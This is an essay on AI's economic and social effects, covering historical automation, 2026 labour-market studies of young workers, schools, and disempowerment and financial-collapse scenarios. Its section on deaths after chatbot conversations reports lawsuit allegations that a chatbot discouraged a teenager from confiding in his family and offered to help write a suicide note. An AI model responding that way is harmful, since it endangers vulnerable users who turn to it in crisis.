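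Most of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not previously employed secretaries. Dial equipment raised productivity only slightly, so it did not create that demand. The most likely explanation is that employers found new uses for the many young women looking for work, much as the task model predicts. The finding is somewhat tentative, because the study can rule out a fall in employment as large as the loss of operator jobs with slightly less than 90% confidence.

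Women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to find them in the census ten years later, since many had married and changed their names. They compared the operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. Operators over 25 were about seven percentage points less likely to have any job a decade later if their city had switched to dial. Those still working had moved into occupations that paid about 5% less than the ones they would otherwise have reached. The older women lost most because more of them had made operating a career, while many of the younger ones would have left within a few years anyway.

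Local economies adjusted well to the loss of switchboard operator jobs, but mostly when other employers were hiring. In places where the Depression had left few such employers, the loss of operator jobs tended to outweigh the growth of new work.

### Industrial robots

Robots are a more recent example. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared American areas between 1990 and 2007, much as Autor, Dorn and Hanson had for Chinese imports. They predicted each area's exposure from the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe, where adoption was further ahead.

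In that period the United States gained about one robot for every thousand workers. In an area with this increase, the employment rate fell by 0.39 percentage points (about six jobs per robot) and the average wage by 0.77%, compared with an area that had no exposure to robots. As with Chinese imports, some of the lost jobs were in local businesses, such as shops and construction firms. Areas that adopted many robots had not been declining beforehand, and the researchers found no similar losses from computers or other machinery.

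The rest of the country gained from cheaper goods and higher profits. After allowing for these gains, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the country lost 0.2 percentage points of employment, or about 3.3 jobs per robot. That would be roughly 400,000 jobs in a country with 200 million people of working age. The national estimate is less certain than the local one because it depends on a model of how areas trade with each other. It also doesn't necessarily apply to other countries. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels found that across a range of countries robots raised productivity and wages, though they reduced work for people with few skills. Robots also seem to have done less harm in Germany and Japan, where factories were short of middle-aged workers.

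Robots therefore fit the bad outcome in the earlier example, at least in the United States, but they did not cause mass unemployment, partly because there were so few of them.

### Where the new jobs came from

Even so, a huge amount of new work has appeared. David Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that about half of American employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed.

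A new job title sometimes describes old work, so these figures may exaggerate how much changed. They also don't show who got the new jobs. A solar panel installer in 2018 is counted the same way whether she used to mine coal or was still at school when the mine closed. In the operators' case, most of the new work went to the next generation.

### Predictions that failed

Around 1930 John Maynard Keynes warned of "technological unemployment". In March 1964 a group of activists and academics, including the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum, "The Triple Revolution". It argued that computers and automatic machines would soon produce almost everything with hardly any workers, and that the government should guarantee everyone an income because jobs could no longer provide one. Congress set up a national commission on automation that same year. In 1966 the commission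 concluded that technology eliminates particular jobs but not work in general, and that unemployment depended mainly on how much people and governments spent. The unemployment rate fell from about 5% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969.

In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief said he did not see how new industries could employ everybody who wanted a job, but they went on to employ nearly all of them.

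The best-known recent alarm came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford, who estimated in 2013 that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine learning researchers judged whether machines could do each of 70 occupations, and an algorithm extended those judgements to about 700. They were estimating which jobs machines could take over, not how many people would be out of work. Thirteen years later, far fewer than 47% of jobs have disappeared, and American unemployment was still under 5% in May 2026, though the two decades don't end until 2033.

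Most of these warnings, like Blinder's list of offshorable jobs, leave out how the rest of the economy responds. In terms of the task model, they estimate displacement but ignore productivity and new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo criticize Frey and Osborne's method for leaving out the economy's response.

### Jobs that disappear in recessions

Automation also doesn't remove jobs at a steady rate. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports a Goldman Sachs analysis of routine jobs, such as clerk, secretary and machine operator. Their share of American employment fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards.

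A likely reason is that dismissing people is unpleasant and disruptive, so a profitable company may keep staff it no longer needs. When orders fall, it has to cut costs, and when they return, it finds that it can manage with fewer clerks by using software that may have been able to do the work for years.

If AI follows this pattern, a calm labour market is weak evidence of how many jobs AI has made vulnerable. Layoffs were historically low in November 2026, which could mean that AI was replacing hardly anyone or that employers were waiting for a downturn to cut jobs. The next recession should help separate these explanations by showing whether employers rehire for jobs that AI can do. Even then, the evidence will need careful interpretation. The 2020 recession, for example, began when a pandemic closed workplaces, and some routine jobs may have vanished for reasons that had little to do with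 machines.

### Is AI different?

Every machine described so far did a narrow kind of work. The disagreement over AI is largely about whether a machine that can do mental work in general will have the same effects.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for regarding AI as a normal technology in a 2025 essay. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, reports that they expect AI to destroy some jobs and create others, with pain in the short run and growth in the long run. Radiologists were an early candidate for replacement, but their numbers and pay are still rising. Narayanan compares a job to a sandwich in which AI shrinks the filling while the bread, meaning the checking and supervision around it, gets thicker.

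The history of the telephone supports the expectation that adoption will be slow. AT&T took nearly a century to automate the connecting of calls, even though the task was easy to describe. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross explain that operators were involved in nearly everything else the company did, so it had to redesign much of its business around the new equipment. Most office jobs are at least as closely connected to the work around them.

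Another argument rests on comparative advantage, the principle that it pays to specialise in what you do best relative to others. Even if AI could do every task better than people, the computing power to run it would be limited, so companies would use it where AI's lead was greatest and hire people for the rest. The prediction that this time machines will do the thinking is also not new, since the 1964 memorandum predicted much the same of computers.

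The opposing case starts from the reinstatement effect, which works only if people are better than machines at the new tasks. A dial switch could only connect calls, so a young woman who could no longer become an operator could become a typist. An AI system that could learn most mental work would compete with her for both jobs, and for any new job that was invented. In the model's terms, N would keep rising, but I would rise with it, and labour's share would not recover. Ricardo described the extreme case in an 1821 letter, writing that if machinery could do all the work that people do, there would be no demand for labour.

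Recursive self-improvement could also make AI advance faster than any earlier technology. Thompson notes that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets. Adoption might take a few years rather than the decades that gave typing jobs time to replace operator jobs, particularly if AI can do some of the reorganising that held AT&T back. The 1964 memorandum was about computers that, unlike today's, could not hold a conversation.

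Comparative advantage implies that people will find something to do, but not that the work will pay enough to live on. Hand-loom weavers kept their trade for decades after the power loom arrived, but they earned about a quarter of what they had made in the good years.

I think the record of earlier automation is good evidence about AI as long as there are still many tasks that people do better, or that customers want or the law requires a person to do. Plausible examples are caring for the sick, repairing old houses and taking legal responsibility for a decision. The record becomes less informative as these tasks become fewer, because no earlier machine created that situation. The failed alarms about earlier machines are a reason to distrust anyone who infers mass unemployment just from AI's ability to do a particular job, but they are much weaker evidence about a machine that could also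 do the jobs that replace the lost ones.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, total employment will probably hold up, but a normal technology can still do lasting damage to the people it displaces. The switch to dial telephones happened under very favourable conditions, because the machines did a narrow job, the rollout was gradual, and many of the workers were young and planned to leave soon anyway. Even so, the older operators were less likely to be working ten years later.

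## What economic and social harm is AI doing now?

In May 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push American unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The five years end in May 2030, so nobody can yet say he was wrong.

Unemployment so far is far below Amodei's forecast. The rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to Carbonaro's *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (2026). At that rate 6.9 million people were unemployed. At 10%, Amodei's lower figure, about 17 million would be. Lichtenberg reports that employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, or 1% of payrolls. In one week in late November, 181,000 people filed new claims for unemployment benefits. That was the lowest number since 1969, according to Marketplace's *What to make of recent unemployment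 data* (2026), though the Thanksgiving holiday reduced it a little.

Hiring is much weaker. U.S. payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, although economists had expected a gain of about 90,000. The government also cut its figures for the previous two months by 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Hourly pay rose by 3.0% over the year while prices rose by nearly 4%. Unemployment can stay low even so, because the workforce is ageing and fewer immigrants are joining it, so fewer new jobs are enough to employ everyone who is looking. The low unemployment rate is good evidence that AI hasn't caused mass layoffs, but it is a poor measure of how hard it is to get a first job.

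Some employers have begun to cite AI when they cut staff. In November, Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate linked large cuts to it, at least by implication. Andy Challenger, whose firm counts announced job cuts, told Marketplace that until then the companies blaming AI had mostly been in technology. Total announced cuts were still well below their 2025 level, and critics suspect that some companies are only using AI as an excuse, which they call "AI washing".

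*Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs estimates a net loss of about 11,000 American jobs a month to AI, down from 16,000 two months earlier. That is less than 1% of monthly layoffs. At that pace, it would take nearly eighty years for AI to add the ten million unemployed people that Amodei's lower figure implies. He was predicting an acceleration, so a small number in 2026 doesn't refute him. But he has since sounded less sure, suggesting that if AI does 90% of a job, people may find plenty to do in the remaining 10%.

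### The missing young workers

The best evidence that AI is already hurting people concerns those in their early twenties. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll provider ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The records covered between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect.

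Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer young workers than they would have had if they had kept pace with the others. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms studied kept growing.

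Nearly all of the shortfall comes from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissing the ones they had, so it barely shows up in layoffs or benefit claims. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude. Employment is flat or rising where they use it more as a helper. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at supplying written-down knowledge, which is much of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at replacing experience.

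They don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause, and the main reason for doubt comes from their own checks. The table shows how far job growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind that in the least exposed fifth, after allowing for other differences between the occupations.

| Allowing for | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
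| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 |
| All three | 8 |

Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap, and the 8 points left in the last row could plausibly be due to chance. Something other than AI may have hurt graduate jobs in general, such as the disruption to schools and universities during the pandemic. Or AI may have hurt them, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the economists want to measure. The payroll data can't show which explanation is right.

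ADP's clients are also not typical employers. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was about 13 points in the ADP data but about 2 in the Census Bureau's large household survey. Both sources show similar gaps of more than 20 points in professional, information and financial services, and they differ mostly in education, health and public administration. Applying the 19% figure to the whole country would be unwise, but the fall in office industries looks real.

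### Interest rates or AI?

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet found that advertisements for the jobs most exposed to AI peaked that spring and then fell sharply. They doubt that companies could have replaced junior staff within months of ChatGPT's launch, because it often made things up and had no business version until August 2023. Both are economists at Google, which has an interest in whether AI is blamed for the decline, but anyone can check their argument.

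They also show how a hiring freeze that applies to all ages can look as if it targets young workers. Suppose a profession has 100 workers at each age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year, but doesn't dismiss anybody either. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks from 400 to 300. Every older group stays the same size because younger colleagues move up into it.

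Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from unemployment benefit records in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. The risk of claiming benefits began to rise in exposed occupations in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's launch. Once the researchers accounted for interest rates, the period since the launch explained almost none of the remaining variation in that risk. New graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim benefits, so the researchers also examined more than ten million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards took exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates had, and this gap also opened before ChatGPT's launch.

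In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the Stanford economists replied that interest rates don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in exposed jobs. Their August figures strengthen the reply, because the gap kept widening for years after rates had peaked. The table shows that the gap also stays the same after allowing for sensitivity to interest rates, although their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and may fit factories and building sites better than offices. The ageing effect can't fully explain the gap either, because the gap also appears among workers aged 18 to 21 and in occupations that few graduates enter.

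Government records provide an independent check. In *You're (not) Hired* (2026), Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, compared state by state, in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. Interest rates may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. Tucker also found that hiring dropped immediately after the launch, which is hard to attribute to AI because few employers can have been using it for much by then. They may have held back because they expected it to improve. But in an experiment that Frank and colleagues cite, employers who saw evidence of what AI could do did not change their hiring plans.

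Higher interest rates probably began the slump and explain much of its first year. They don't explain well why the gap was still growing in 2026. AI is a more likely cause of the later part, along with remote work, which makes it harder for new staff to learn from colleagues.

### Graduates, freelancers and everyone else

Some of the newest papers seem to contradict each other about how AI affects new graduates. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Orr, Tucker and Warren, rated college majors by how exposed their graduates' usual jobs were to AI. Among new graduates from the most exposed majors, the employment rate fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries.

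Yet Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in graduate unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates enter the job market. They used the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. That rate leaves out people who have given up looking, as Ozimek and Goldschlag had already pointed out, so Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who said they wanted a job but weren't searching. This added nearly two points to the rate, but they still found no significant rise.

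A graduate who hoped to become an analyst but works in a shop counts as employed, so pay can fall without unemployment rising. This can't have happened to a large share of all graduates, though. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* cites New York Federal Reserve figures showing that the share working in jobs that don't require a degree has risen only slightly of late and was higher in 2017. The losses seem to be concentrated in certain majors, and the household survey may be too small to detect them.

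Studies of the whole labour market find even less. Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab tracked the mix of occupations for 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. Brookings summarises the result as broad stability, whereas large-scale automation should have reduced the number of workers in the occupations most at risk. This doesn't contradict the Stanford study, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of its sample, so a fall in their employment hardly changes the total.

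According to Iscenko and Curto Millet, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that employment also fell among young Danes, but their comparison of workplaces that had adopted AI with others did not indicate that AI was the cause. By contrast, ProMarket reports that Magnus Lodefalk and colleagues found that AI slowed the hiring of the youngest workers without reducing the total number of jobs.

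Freelancers may be the clearest case of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study of an online marketplace where, four months after ChatGPT's launch, writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. The objection about timing is much weaker here, because a client who wants a product description can try a chatbot the same day, while a company needs months to reorganise a department.

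### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The average economist gave a 61% chance that AI would make at least moderate progress by 2030, a level that includes automating nearly all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days. Even so, the median forecasts were close to existing trends, with economic growth of 2.5% a year and a small fall in the share of adults in work, similar to what an ageing population would cause anyway.

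The researchers also described a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Economists gave this a 14% chance. If it happened, they expected labour-force participation, the share of adults working or looking for work, to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. They attributed about half of the fall, or roughly ten million jobs, to AI. They were far from certain, with a range of 45.5% to 61% for 2050.

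Labor force participation can fall without unemployment rising. But the Forecasting Research Institute also reports that economists forecast only 6% unemployment in the rapid scenario, so they disagree with Amodei even when they assume AI as capable as he expects. Earlier forecasters underestimated AI progress, so the 14% probability given to the rapid scenario may well be too low, but raising it wouldn't change what economists think would happen in that scenario. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive, and there is no data yet from any country on those economic effects.

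Nearly 72% of the economists supported retraining for workers at risk. They expected it to add about 2.8 million people to the labour force in the rapid scenario, and gave it a 10% chance of becoming policy.

Goldman Sachs expects more disruption, but later. In October 2026 its economist Joseph Briggs estimated that AI could displace up to 9% of workers during the transition, or about 15 million people at today's level of employment. They wouldn't all lose their jobs at once, and many would find others, so this isn't a forecast of 9% unemployment. The bank forecasts another year of little hiring and firing in 2027, with larger losses in the years after, partly because automation tends to eliminate jobs mainly in recessions. Few layoffs in 2027 would therefore be consistent with both Goldman's forecast and the view that no wave of layoffs is coming.

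### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Job losses are only part of the harm that people attribute to AI today. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play friends, romantic partners and fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, which had hired the company's founders. A federal judge let most of the case proceed in May 2025. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

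General-purpose chatbots have led to similar cases. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help him write a suicide note. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. Other families have sued since.

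Transcripts make these cases stronger than older lawsuits that blamed films or music for a suicide, because a court can read what the chatbot wrote to a particular person in his last weeks. Transcripts can't show what he would have done without the chatbot, but the law doesn't require that kind of certainty. In California, for example, a family generally has to show that a product was a substantial factor in a death, not the only one.

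It is much harder to tell whether chatbots cause more suicides overall. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. With 800 million users at the time, that was more than a million people. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, so among 800 million people of average risk there would be about 72,000 suicides a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. If ChatGPT raised or lowered that risk by 2%, it would cause or prevent over 1,400 deaths a year. We couldn't distinguish these cases by counting lawsuits, because prevented suicides don't lead to lawsuits.

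Experiments on chatbot use have mostly measured loneliness. Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks in 2025. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and saw less of other people. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to the heavier use. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, at least in the short run.

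There is strong evidence that chatbots have given dangerous answers to vulnerable people, and some who died would plausibly have lived without those answers. Compensation may be hard to collect. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* reports that Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Bankruptcy usually halts lawsuits against a company and leaves the people suing to compete with its other creditors.

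### Schools

In September 2026 the two largest American school districts restricted students' use of generative AI, which produces text and images. New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

Researchers can test the effects of chatbots on learning more directly than their effects on suicide, because they can randomly assign which students get one. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025). Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without one, but scored 17% worse than them on a later exam taken without AI. Other students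 used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. They did even better in practice, and about as well on the exam as students who had practised without AI. The ordinary chatbot therefore harmed learning, at least in this subject and over a few lessons, and changing its design mostly removed the harm.

A World Bank experiment in Nigeria found large gains after six weeks of after-school English lessons with a chatbot and a teacher. But the comparison group had no extra lessons, so much of the gain may have come from the teacher and the additional hours.

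Such experiments are still rare. A Stanford review of 1,686 papers found only 52 that could test cause and effect, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026). Students generally learned more when AI explained things or set exercises than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

That supports stopping students from getting chatbots to do their assignments, but it is weaker support for banning every use, and a rule that applies at school may do little about homework. AI also can't have caused much of the long decline in American test scores, which began years before ChatGPT. The bans might at least produce better evidence if the districts compare their results with those of similar schools that still allow AI.

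### Students leaving computer science

US undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, even though total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. Over two years, these programmes have lost 18% of their undergraduates and 27% of their graduate students. Business Standard reported these National Student Clearinghouse figures in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026).

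The enrolment figures can't establish the cause given in that headline. Technology companies cut back on hiring from 2022, after a boom during the pandemic, and students noticed. Long before generative AI, the number of new computer science majors at American research universities roughly halved between 2000 and 2007, after the dot-com crash. American graduate programmes in the subject also depend heavily on foreign students, so tighter visa rules may explain part of the steeper fall there.

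The Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* found no sign that students were turning away from AI-exposed degrees in general. Goldman Sachs, which scored more than 180 majors by the automation risk of the jobs their graduates take, thinks students may now be reacting faster than in the past. According to the bank, as reported by Fortune (2026), students usually need a few years to see how earlier graduates have fared, but AI is so prominent in the news that they may not be waiting.

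AI could therefore be reducing enrolment in computer science even if it hasn't taken any programmers' jobs, because students choose a degree based on the job market they expect in four years. Their expectations may be wrong. Frank and colleagues compared millions of university syllabuses with graduates' careers and found that, after ChatGPT's launch, graduates whose courses had covered more of the skills that language models affect found their first job sooner. Those who went into occupations highly exposed to AI also started on higher pay.

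## Could mass job loss become a catastrophe in itself?

AI could take a third of all jobs in ten years without causing a catastrophe as most forecasters define it, because the job losses need not kill anyone and society could recover. Some researchers think this underrates job loss. They argue that people have power over companies and governments largely because those institutions need their work. If AI did nearly all the work, the same process that left people unemployed could also make humans permanently lose control of their future, even if no machine rebelled.

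### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts with the question of why economies and governments give people much of what they want. Part of the reason is that people vote, strike and choose what to buy. A less visible reason is that institutions can't function without people. A town has coffee shops because farmers, drivers and baristas are paid to supply coffee and residents have wages to spend on it. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of GDP (the value of everything the country produces), and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

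Governments need citizens to pay taxes, to apply the law as officials and judges, and to serve as soldiers and police. Soldiers and police sometimes refuse orders, so even a dictator can't mistreat everyone. Rulers who wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

From there the argument has five steps:

1. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at almost all work, and competition pushes companies and states to use it.
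2. Companies and states stop needing people's labour, taxes and military service.
3. Because they no longer need people, they gradually stop serving them.
4. As each institution drifts, it becomes less able to correct the others.
5. People can no longer regain control.

This could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system involved does exactly what its owner asks. Aligning individual systems would therefore not prevent it.

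Several pressures drive the first step. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that lets AI act faster, and a government may fear falling behind a rival state. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human staff but have few such obligations for AI. Workers may also speed up the change by not training for jobs they expect to disappear, as some students may already be doing in computer science.

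Kulveit and colleagues also expect the obvious remedies to undermine one another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This prevents poverty, but citizens depend on the government for money, and the government no longer needs their taxes. The companies can also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising against the tax, as tobacco companies did for decades against regulation.

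People might end up richer than they are today but with little say over what the economy produces, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the absolute version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities, which could lead to extinction. People disagree about whether the relative version, a comfortable retirement, counts as doom.

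In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes a similar future, in which AI concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions, as a "tail risk", an unlikely but very bad outcome. Carvalho thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, base a similar argument on countries that live off oil or minerals. Such countries often do less for their people than countries with more varied economies, a pattern that economists call the resource curse. One explanation is that a ruler who can sell oil gains little from educating people whose taxes he doesn't need. Drago and Laine expect AI to create a stronger version of this incentive. Oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop other industries, and they still need people to pump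 it and to protect them. AI wouldn't run out, and with robots it could do that work too.

But oil states have had very different outcomes, which counts against the third step, from not needing people to not serving them. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources, and both had been under the same autocrats since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. (In arguing for a tax on AI, *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) gives Oman as a country where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to square with these figures.)

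Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers spent money on welfare because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and armed drones could remove that fear. Norway is more encouraging, because it was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and it saved the proceeds in a fund now worth over $300,000 per citizen. Many of the countries adopting AI fastest are democracies too. But oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue, and Norway still needs most of its people to work, so we can't learn from it how a democracy would treat citizens whose work it didn't need.

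### A build-up of smaller harms

In most stories about AI and extinction, a superintelligent system does the damage quickly. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms weaken society over the years until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a permanent collapse.

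Her example is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments have tried to pay everyone a basic income, but companies have resisted the taxes needed to fund it. The richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos have made public debate nearly impossible, and surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments can't cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

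Job loss is one of several weaknesses in this story, and the collapse begins with the cyberattack. The example therefore supports the view that unemployment makes other disasters worse, but it doesn't show that unemployment could itself be the disaster.

Kasirzadeh considers an objection to the claim that the catastrophe would be permanent, which is that humanity has survived and recovered from the collapse of past civilisations. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed. Connection explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but not why the survivors would never rebuild. Kulveit and colleagues answer the objection better, because in their account the institutions that exclude people keep working well and so can go on excluding them.

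### The economic route to collapse

Mass job loss might also cause harm much faster, by setting off a financial crisis. In February 2026 Citrini Research, which writes for investors, published an essay with Alap Shah, written as a memo from June 2028. Its preface, quoted in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the memo, American unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak.

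In the scenario, AI causes the crisis by working as well as its makers hope. Companies replace office staff, who then have less to spend. Other companies lose customers and cut costs by replacing more staff. Borrowers struggle to repay their loans. Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) reports that in the scenario, private credit (lending by investment funds instead of banks) begins to fail, and the $13 trillion mortgage market comes under threat.

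The essay alarmed Wall Street, and Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, sums up Flight's charge as ignorance of "macro fundamentals". A simple example shows how standard economics would analyze such a spiral. Suppose workers earn $60 of every $100 of income and spend 95% of it, while company owners earn $40 and spend half. If AI moves $10 from workers to owners, workers spend $9.50 less and owners spend $5 more, so consumer spending falls by $4.50, less than half of the lost wages.

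Several things could fill that gap. Owners might invest the money they don't spend, for instance in building data centres, which would employ builders and electricians. If AI lowers prices, everyone's remaining income buys more. The government could borrow a little under $5 and give it to the displaced workers, who would spend nearly all of it.

None of these is certain to work in time. Owners may not invest if their customers are disappearing. Lower prices don't reduce a mortgage, so a family that has lost a salary may default even though its shopping costs less. Congress could argue for a year before it sends anyone money. A severe crash is therefore possible, but it would become a permanent collapse only if governments and central banks kept failing for years in a country able to produce more than ever.

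The scenario's figures are also less extreme than its reputation suggests. American unemployment reached 10.0% in 2009 and 14.8% in April 2020, and the S&P 500 lost more than half its value between 2007 and 2009. Unlike in those downturns, employers might not rehire when demand recovered. To match the memo, unemployment would have to more than double between late 2026 and June 2028.

A crash like this is nearly the opposite of gradual disempowerment, in which output keeps growing and people may not notice what they are losing. A crash could protect human control, since voters who have lost their jobs and savings tend to demand action. But it could also lead them to grant a government emergency powers that it never gives up.

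### Must AI replace nearly everyone?

The first of the five steps is the easiest to doubt. Earlier machines left plenty of work for people, and AI may do the same. If people still did even a fifth of all work, companies and states would still need them, and a general strike would harm both.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI could do the new jobs too. They also present a simplified model in which wages rise for years as AI makes the remaining human work more valuable, then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks. Nobody has observed such a collapse, but if the model is right, high wages in the early years would not prove that workers are safe.

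The requirement for near-total automation raises another objection. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* commented that an AI able to run the whole economy would already be dangerous enough to take over by force, which made it hard to worry about jobs. The reader doesn't dispute the five steps but thinks something worse would happen first. This objection is persuasive if alignment fails, but if alignment succeeds, AI systems will obey their owners, and people without work will have to worry about what those owners want.

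### Votes, pensions and police

One objection to the third step is that people could still vote even if AI took most jobs. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, notes that humans will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. There should also be enough money to support everyone. In the model used in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), AI raises some workers' pay and lowers others', but total output grows, so taxes and subsidies could leave every worker better off.

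Even if a model shows that sharing the gains from AI is affordable, the people who receive them may not have to share them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that without redistributive policies, a narrow group, such as the owners of AI companies and data centres, would capture most of the gains. Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections might continue but matter less, as politicians rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and explain existing ones. A country that taxed AI heavily might also fall behind one that didn't.

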